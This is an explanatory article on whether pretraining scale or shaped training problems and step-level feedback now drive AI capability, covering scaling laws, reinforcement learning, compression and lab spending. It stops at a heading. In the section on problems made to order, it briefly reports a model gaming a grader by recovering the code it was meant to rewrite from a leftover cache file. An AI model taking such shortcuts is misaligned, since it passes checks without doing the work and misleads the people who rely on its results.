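# Is scale giving way to shaped difficulty and process supervision as the main driver of AI capability?

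## What scale, shaped difficulty and process supervision mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The result is called the base model. The second stage, post-training, covers all later training. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

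For years, AI progress came mainly from pretraining. Developers trained bigger models on more text, and simple formulas could forecast the improvements. Some researchers now argue that this kind of scaling has diminishing returns, and that capability comes more from keeping training problems near the edge of what the model can do (shaped difficulty) and from feedback on the intermediate steps of a solution (process supervision). Others think scale is still the main driver. Still others think reinforcement learning (RL) helps mostly by getting the model to write out more reasoning before it answers, which uses more inference compute, the computation that goes into producing an answer.

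### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn the tokens so far into a prediction. Compute is the amount of arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. In this dispute, scale usually means parameters, training tokens and the compute that follows from multiplying them.

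The model's parameters start as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains why many researchers describe this as compression. A file can store a predictable token in very few bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, relies on the same equivalence and treats most other AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor.

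The standard score for this skill is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss is the average over every token in a test text, so lower is better.

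Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave one just as unsure about the next token. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.7 options, and 0.76 to about 2.1. Both values come from a series covering 13 models that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the series uses a fixed test set from the company's own codebase. The 0.99 is for GPT-3.5, from 2022. Between the two values, the typical probability given to the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%.

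Loss does not capture anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still rates loss as an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also shifts with the test text and with how a developer splits text into tokens, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises as a problem for comparing different companies' figures.

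### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, training tokens or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute, allocated optimally, cut it by about 11%. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered. Increasing only the model size or only the amount of text soon brought diminishing returns.

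The paper also gave advice on how to spend a compute budget, which did not last. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years followed that pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind instead found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters. The disagreement came partly from method. Kaplan and colleagues had used a single learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments shrink during training, for all their runs. Loss measured halfway through such a schedule is higher than for a run planned to end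 there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, and small models gave misleading projections for large ones.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

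The Chinchilla formula, with *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens, is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten, twice.

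| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.123. The next takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers it by 0.061. Because the formula already includes diminishing returns, a developer who gets less from each extra dollar has not shown that the law has broken. If it had, large models would have higher losses than the formula predicts. The formula predicts only loss, so the effect of a 0.061 drop on useful work has to be measured separately.

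The constants also deserve some caution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit from a partial reconstruction of the data, questioned Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence intervals. The table's lower rows lie far outside the range of the original experiments. The floor of 1.69 is not universal either, as OpenAI's figure of 0.76 shows. Code is more predictable than prose. Chinchilla needed 0.337 bits per byte to encode code from GitHub and 0.667 for ordinary web text.

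### One step of reinforcement learning

Unlike pretraining, where the text already contains the next token, RL needs a grader. Developers supply it as part of an RL environment, which is a set of tasks with any tools they require and an automatic way to score the results. An environment for programming might consist of a code repository and tests. For mathematics, a list of problems with known answers can be enough.

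Suppose a model makes four attempts to work out how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The usual method is to write 360 as a product of primes, 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent to get 4, 3 and 2, and multiply these to get 24.

| Attempt | Prime factors | Exponents plus one | Multiplication | Answer | Outcome reward |
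|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | 24 | 1 |
| B | wrong (2² × 3³ × 5) | right | right | 24 | 1 |
| C | right | right | wrong | 20 | 0 |
| D | right | wrong (adds nothing) | right | 6 | 0 |

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Attempts A and B score 1, C and D score 0, and the average is 0.5. In one common version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens in A and B more probable and those in C and D less probable. A training run repeats this step over a great many problems, in the hope of strengthening habits that tend to produce right answers over those that don't.

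In any single training step, the signal is crude. Attempt B has the wrong factors (2² × 3³ × 5 is 540, which also happens to have 24 divisors), but the program reinforces that mistake along with everything else. Attempt C has only one mistake, at the end, but the program discourages its two correct steps too.

Process supervision scores the steps. A person, or a grader trained for the purpose, marks each cell of the table separately, so the adjustment can favour the first two steps of C and count against the faulty factorisation in B. This gives more information per attempt but takes more work than comparing a final answer with 24, because the grader has to understand each step to judge it. A trained grader can get that wrong.

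Changing the difficulty means replacing the problem while keeping the grading the same. If the model improves until all four attempts produce 24, every score equals the average, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that step. The same happens if all four attempts fail. Useful problems have a pass rate (the share of attempts that are correct) somewhere in between. The developer might therefore ask for the smallest whole number with exactly 24 divisors. The answer is 360, but now the model has to search for it. If the model cannot yet solve the original problem for 360, the developer could ask about 8 instead. Shaped difficulty means choosing, ordering or generating problems in this way, and a curriculum is a schedule that changes the difficulty during training.

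Developers can scale RL too, by using more compute to train on more problems, make more attempts at each, or allow longer attempts. If a model improves after a carefully designed RL run, the improvement might come from the design or from the amount of training. Only a comparison between runs with the same amount of training can isolate the effect of the design.

### Two ways to measure the result

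RL researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is 65% in ten tries and above 99% in fifty. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe a study by Brown and colleagues in which pass@k rose log-linearly with *k*, so each doubling of the number of attempts added about the same number of percentage points. The measure is useful in this dispute because it helps distinguish greater reliability from the ability to solve new problems. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at a large *k*, the model has become more reliable on problems that it could already sometimes solve.

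For capability in general, the usual difficulty is that tests wear out. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group, so no single test spans the period at issue. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stitches many of them together. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a statistical fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, all at once, from the table of who scored what. The expected score is then:

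score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. An increase from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 25% to 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a gentler slope, so the same increase raises the expected score only from 39% to 59%.

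The ECI's units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On its list, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 162. Some differences are uncertain, since the 90% interval for that GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index. A larger limitation for this question is that the ECI measures the finished model, so it combines the effects of pretraining, RL and the length of the model's reasoning in one number, whereas loss isolates the effect of pretraining. Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from comparing ECI scores with loss.

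### What "main driver" can mean

People who disagree about the main driver of AI capability are often answering different questions.

Sometimes they mean something capability could not exist without, and pretraining clearly qualifies. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training helps the model access it. In the divisor example, a model with random parameters would never produce a correct attempt for RL to reinforce. But a precondition need not explain recent progress, just as electricity is necessary for computing but doesn't explain the advances of the past three years.

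That suggests reading the question historically, as asking what produced most of the recent gain. Answering it requires holding one factor fixed while the others vary. For example, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, asked how quickly ECI scores rise over time among models whose base models have the same loss. Any such gain must come from something that loss does not capture. The factors' contributions can never be separated entirely cleanly, because the factors interact. A better base model solves more of its training problems, which gives RL more to learn from, and whether to credit the extra gain to the base model or to RL is a matter of convention.

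An investor or a research director wants to know instead where additional spending would improve capability most, and past contributions are a poor guide to that. The Chinchilla formula can be used to answer a narrow version of the question. Starting from the Chinchilla model, ten times as many tokens would lower the predicted loss by 0.078, and ten times as many parameters would lower it by 0.045, for the same increase in training compute. The next dollar should therefore go to text. No comparably settled formula covers the wider choice between more pretraining, more RL, better-chosen problems, step-by-step grading and longer answers. The best choice also changes over time, because an option that a developer neglects for a while tends to become the one that offers the most improvement per dollar.

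People in this dispute can therefore agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Someone could consistently believe that no capable model is possible without large-scale pretraining, that RL produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that the best use of the next billion dollars is a larger pretraining run. Someone else could accept the first two claims but spend the billion on harder problems and better graders. A falling loss curve would not settle their disagreement, because it shows that pretraining still works but not what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

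## The view that scale is still the main driver

Pachocki makes a bold recent case for this view, arguing that most AI methods only harness the intelligence of a well-trained compressor. In Pachocki's account, the intelligence comes mostly from this one source, even though modern AI looks from a distance like ordinary software, with a different technique for each ability. If that is right, anyone who wants to understand the pace of AI should watch how good the compressors are getting.

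*OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports two observations that Pachocki offers in support. Writing out reasoning step by step became productive at about GPT-4's level of loss, which helped lead to today's reasoning models. Later, when OpenAI's losses fell below 0.8, its models became far stronger in mathematics and cybersecurity. But both observations come from one company and show only that the changes happened at about the same time. OpenAI was also expanding its RL during the later period, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more RL.

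### Why good prediction requires a model of the subject

The case for compression starts with a formula for the number of bits needed to store a token. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, storing that token takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. Adding up the bits for all tokens gives the length of the compressed file, and Greene notes that arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of that total on long texts.

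Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The sender divides it into one slice for each possible token, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the slice for the actual token, divides it in the same way for the next token, and repeats this to the end of the text. Any number inside the final slice identifies the whole text. A receiver with the same model recovers the tokens by repeating the divisions and checking which slice contains the number each time. Apart from a difference in units, pretraining loss is the length of the compressed file divided by the number of tokens, so lowering the loss on a text is the same as shortening its file.

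Compressing text into a shorter file may require something like understanding. Suppose the text contains a receipt for three notebooks at £4 each and two pens at £1.50 each, with a total of £15. The number of bits needed to store "15" depends on what the model has learned.

| What the model has learned | Probability of "15" | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50,257 equally likely tokens) | 0.00002 | 15.6 |
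| A number follows a pound sign | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| A few cheap items have a small total | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| How to multiply and add the prices | 0.98 | 0.03 |

A model that knows only how receipts look can do no better than the third row. To save the last five bits, it has to do the sum. It could memorize this receipt, but learning one procedure for arithmetic takes far fewer parameters than memorizing every receipt with different prices. Similarly, a model can predict the next move in a chess commentary more easily if it tracks the pieces, and the output of a program more easily if it can follow the code.

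OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team used the same reasoning, according to the software company Weights & Biases. The team appealed to Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical method that predicts from the programs that could have produced the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. A short program can reproduce a long text only by exploiting the text's structure.

The receiver also needs the model, which may be larger than the file. To avoid sending the model, sender and receiver can start with identical untrained models and train them on each passage as they go. The file's length is then the sum of the losses over the training run, so the best compressor is the model that learns fastest. The GPT-4.5 team also equated fast learning with efficient compression.

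*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence as well. It found a nearly linear relationship between how well public language models compress text and their average benchmark scores. The models also differ in size, training text and compute, so this correlation doesn't establish that better compression causes the higher scores. The theoretical argument doesn't guarantee understanding in any particular case either, because training favours whatever lowers the loss, including shallow cues that happen to work.

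The receipt example also shows why a small fall in loss can matter a lot. If sums like this one come up once in 10,000 tokens, a model that learns to do them lowers its average loss by only about 0.0005 bits per token, which is easy to miss.

### The Bitter Lesson

The older source of this view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that can use increasing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned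 features replaced hand-designed ones.

Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning overtake other methods because they can make use of it. A believer in scale can see hand-picked training problems and human-marked reasoning steps as the latest kinds of built-in human knowledge that computation will make unnecessary.

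Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports pretraining less clearly than its admirers sometimes suppose. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of computation, but it also depends on a vast stock of human knowledge in the form of text. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models for this reason. The lesson counts against methods that need more human effort for every gain. Only some kinds of shaped training do, because a program can choose training problems at a scale no team of people could match.

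Raschka holds a more moderate version of the view, which adds a third part, the harness, to the division between pretraining and post-training. Pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets the model apply it. Raschka calls pretraining "boring" next to RL but expects the big labs to keep investing in it. Some of the gains Raschka expects would come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training text, which isn't scale in the usual sense. This division also makes post-training important, because the model needs it to use what it learned in pretraining.

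### What scaling needs in order to work

Making a model bigger improves it only if several other things are right, which helps explain why researchers took so long to discover the benefits of scale.

The training objective has to keep rewarding finer detail. A model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can label every one correctly while ignoring most of each picture, whereas a text predictor can almost always improve. The network has to be able to represent the patterns in the data. The corrections have to pass through its many layers without exploding or fading, and the procedure that applies them must stay stable over a very long run. The engineering also has to be sound, because a bug that leaks a little information about the next token may be harmless in a small model but ruin a large one that learns to exploit it.

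The data matter most for the dispute over shaped difficulty. A model soon learns everything in text that is too simple, and can learn nothing from text that is too random. Scaling works best when the data always contain something slightly rarer or more complicated to learn. Very large collections of human writing seem to have this property, since spelling and grammar appear in every sentence, common facts in many documents, and the techniques of a specialized branch of mathematics in a few.

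The model then learns this material in a rough order. For each token, the correction to the model's score for the right answer is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that answer. The correction is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.9 when *p* is 0.1. Common patterns get the most practice, so the model learns them first. Their corrections then shrink, and rarer patterns account for more of the remaining correction. The result resembles a curriculum, although the text arrives shuffled and nobody has ranked it by difficulty.

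In RL, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. In pretraining, a token the model gave a probability of 0.001 produces almost the largest possible correction, because the text contains the right answer. A pretraining team can therefore leave hard material in the mix for the model to learn eventually, while an RL team has to find problems the model can sometimes solve. This is probably the best argument that scale can replace shaped difficulty, but it applies only where the right answers already exist in writing.

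The free curriculum has weaknesses even there. A stranger's surname is hard to predict and produces a large correction, but the model learns almost nothing from it. Text that is difficult for people can also be easy for a model to predict. Mathematical writing often has a lower loss than a rambling personal blog because it follows stricter rules. Web text also contains few worked examples of what developers now want most, such as finding a new proof or building a large program from scratch. Developers fill this gap by paying experts to write examples or by generating them with other models, which means that people are designing the difficulty of that data.

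### Does a lower loss make a model more useful?

Scaling laws predict loss, which is not why people buy language models. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, accepts that loss will keep falling but says the scaling laws don't support the grander forecasts people base on them.

The essay also offers the best reply to the objection, an analogy with chip factories, where a chip must survive hundreds or thousands of steps. If a task has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 36.8% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A tiny improvement in prediction could therefore take a test from looking impossible to looking nearly solved. The calculation assumes that errors are random and that any single error ruins the task. If a model fails because it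 can't do one kind of step, becoming more reliable at the others won't help much. If it can notice and correct its mistakes, the 36.8% estimate is too low.

So small falls in loss can have large effects, but people can't use this to predict which abilities will appear or when. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. Matching abilities to losses afterwards is much easier. Large improvements can also occur without showing up in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

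### What counts as scale

A defender of scale can answer that o3 is also an example of scaling. In its announcement of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said that large-scale RL followed the same trend as pretraining, in which more compute gives better performance, and described the work as "retracing the scaling path". Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its model MAI-Thinking-1 so that, over many thousands of steps, each doubling of training would keep adding a similar amount to the score.

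This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the view with much less content. Over the years, people have used "scaling" to mean more parameters, more text, better text, more RL and longer answers. The well-established laws cover only how loss on a fixed kind of text depends on parameters, tokens and compute. If "scaling" covers every use of extra computation, then a carefully designed RL run counts as evidence for scale, and so would almost any other result. The wider claim would still rule out large gains from better methods at the same compute, but such gains are common.

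Efficiency gains are common even within pretraining. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That ceiling is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. Magic then used ten times as much compute and beat every publicly available open base model on tests of perplexity.

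These results fit Pachocki's thesis, which concerns how good the compressor is, however the developer achieved it. They fit much less well with the idea that progress comes from using more compute. Falling loss is more direct evidence that better pretraining is the main driver than that more scale is. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to distinguish the two claims.

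### What would test the view

A fair test has to define scale before anyone looks at the results. Suppose the claim is that capability comes mainly from better pretraining, as measured by loss. If two base models are given identical post-training, the one with the lower loss should then usually perform better. More RL on an unchanged base model should bring smaller and smaller gains until performance levels off, at a higher point for a better base. The claim is compatible with a temporary burst of progress at a fixed loss, such as developers might get from a method they had neglected, but not with year after year of such progress. Ivanov found that open-weight models released over 18 months did keep improving at fixed loss.

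The Bitter Lesson implies that hand-chosen problems and human feedback on reasoning steps should help most when compute is scarce, and that their advantage over simpler training should shrink as training runs get larger. If the advantage holds steady or grows, the lesson is a poor guide to these methods.

A cap on loss would test this view unusually directly. Pachocki has proposed, for safety reasons, that labs agree not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If other methods mostly make use of what pretraining provides, capability gains should slow sharply under such a cap once labs have exhausted the easy improvements. Anthropic replied, in Lorica's summary, that labs would have an incentive to get more out of RL instead, which is a concern only if RL can deliver substantial gains without a better base model.

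## The view that shaped training has taken over

Many researchers think RL can already deliver large gains without a better base model. They think pretraining gives a model general knowledge and skills, and that progress after that depends mostly on which problems it is trained on and what feedback it gets. Some came to this view because they expected the supply of text for pretraining to run out. Others had spent their careers on systems that learn by trial and error.

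### How the claim developed

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and a leading early advocate of scaling, gave the best-known warning about the limited supply of training text in December 2024. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He argued that better chips, better algorithms and bigger clusters keep adding compute, but the data isn't growing because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, but according to Low (2024), he believed existing data could still take AI further.

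Four months later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that the main source of improvement would become experience, meaning data that an AI system produces by acting and observing the result, such as running a program and reading the error message. They expect this data to eventually dwarf the human data in today's systems. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson". Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

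In June 2025, Dylan Patel and Kourabi (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, claimed in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that RL was already the reason for the rapid progress of reasoning models, but judged that labs were still spending little on it compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that labs were concentrating on RL compute and that the major gains were coming from it. Their main example was OpenAI, which they said had built its flagship models for 18 months, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, on a single base model.

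Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, gave a similar account of 2025, which Willison quotes. He wrote that RL with automatic graders added so much capability per dollar that labs gave it compute they had intended for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, he said, but their RL runs became much longer.

Sutskever's position is harder to classify. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Companies had loved pretraining, he said, because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. But he didn't present today's RL as the answer.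 He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalize far worse than people, and he declined to discuss his ideas for fixing it.

### Why text might stop being enough

The argument starts with the supply of training text. Under the Chinchilla rule, using 100 times the compute takes ten times as many tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At the same ratio, a run with 100 times V4-Pro's compute would take 330 trillion tokens. A developer with enough money can buy the chips for such a run but may not find enough text.

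SemiAnalysis had already discussed this limit in its December 2024 report *Scaling Laws* (not the lecture notes of the same name). It judged that labs had exhausted the most useful sources, such as textbooks and documentation, and that most of what remained was of lower quality. It also described ways around the problem, noting that Meta alone had roughly 100 times as much data as the public internet, that people were uploading 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day, and that models could generate training text. The shortage is therefore of good public text, and it threatens pretraining on that text more than pretraining in general.

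A data shortage matters more if a strong model learns little from each extra page. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that an untrained model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token. Late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text, only about 3 bits remain, and some of those concern details of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Silver and Sutton likewise argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data that can improve a strong model.

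Human text also can't contain a theorem that nobody has proved. Silver and Sutton imagine a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. A model trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People made that progress by testing ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates their writing can't do. Human graders can impose a similar limit, because raters who judge proposals before anyone tries them will mark down good ideas they don't appreciate.

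### Problems made to order

Problems with checkable answers offer a way past these limits, because a computer can produce more of them. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through trial and error. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

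Programming works in much the same way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026 by the maker of a popular coding tool, describes a method that starts with a working program and its tests. An AI agent deletes one feature and leaves the rest running. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests are used to check its work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working code and combines several small ones to make a harder task. In both methods the developer knows a solution exists, because the program worked before.

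Training problems have to get harder as the model improves. Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed procedure for generating data will soon fall behind the learner. Cursor saw this happen when its model began to solve most of its training problems, which left RL little to learn from, so the team selected and created harder ones during the run. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version.

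Grading also gives a model feedback on its own attempts, including mistakes that no textbook author would think to mention. Silver and Sutton want these grades to come from consequences wherever possible, such as a student's exam results for a tutoring system or the measured strength of a new material. Some developers also correct individual steps, as Cursor did when its model called a tool that wasn't available.

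Automatic graders check only what their designers thought to check, so a harder problem is useful only if the model can't pass by taking a shortcut. In one of Cursor's deleted-feature tasks, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the code it was supposed to rewrite.

### Self-play as a precedent

AlphaZero is the best precedent for this kind of training. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) but no human games, and it learned by playing itself. Before each move, the program searched ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result, which the rules determined, and to favour the moves that the search had ranked highest. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero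 therefore had feedback on every move as well as on the outcome.

Self-play also kept the difficulty right automatically. As Ord notes, a result with two possible outcomes conveys the most information, one bit, when each is equally likely. Under the Elo formula for chess ratings, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Suppose a learner plays only one opponent, who starts out equally strong and never improves. The table ignores draws.

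| Learner's improvement (rating points) | Win rate against the fixed opponent | Information per game (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.44 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.08 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

A learner that plays an up-to-date copy of itself wins 50% of its games however strong it becomes, so each result provides one bit of information. After the learner improves by 800 points, about 12 games against the old opponent would provide as much information as one game of self-play.

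AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But Silver and Sutton also stress how well it scaled with a larger network, more games and more computing time per move. Because its shaped training made good use of scale, AlphaZero is a poor precedent for shaped training without it.

The analogy with language models is also imperfect. In chess, the opponent makes the game difficult and the rules determine the result exactly. A model that writes problems for another model has to make them valid and gradable as well as hard. Silver and Sutton concede that the older game-playing systems never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that self-play had interested him because it creates models using compute without data. He considers the traditional form too narrow because competing agents mainly learn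 skills such as negotiation and strategy. He sees a newer form of self-play in training that gives one model an incentive to find mistakes in another's work.

### Where the money has gone

Developers' own documents show that post-training has grown from an inexpensive last step into a major part of the budget. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek attributed open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little post-training compute, and generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to help close the gap. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports using more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain the base model.

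| Model or developer | Post-training compute, relative to pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | probably under 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen (Alibaba), around the start of 2026 | about 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | developer |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | developer |

The ratios vary widely, and the last row needs care because Cursor gave neither the size of the base model nor the amount of compute. A ratio above 100% is much easier to reach when the base model took little compute to pretrain. The evidence for the largest labs is even weaker. When Sutskever said that companies now use more compute on RL than on pretraining, he was relying on what people had said on Twitter.

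Labs also buy the problems themselves. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. Some of these companies copy websites, such as food-delivery services, for models to practise using. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers. Programming tasks are in the greatest demand, partly because so little raw material is suitable. One public project, SWE-rebench, got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a yield of less than 5%. In July 2026, 许 reported in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that the labs' data budgets would exceed $10 billion that year and that a single high-quality software-engineering task could cost more than $10,000.

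These are large sums, but spending on compute is much larger. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. Even if the balance between pretraining and RL is changing, labs are not cutting back on scale overall.

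### Does shaping replace scale?

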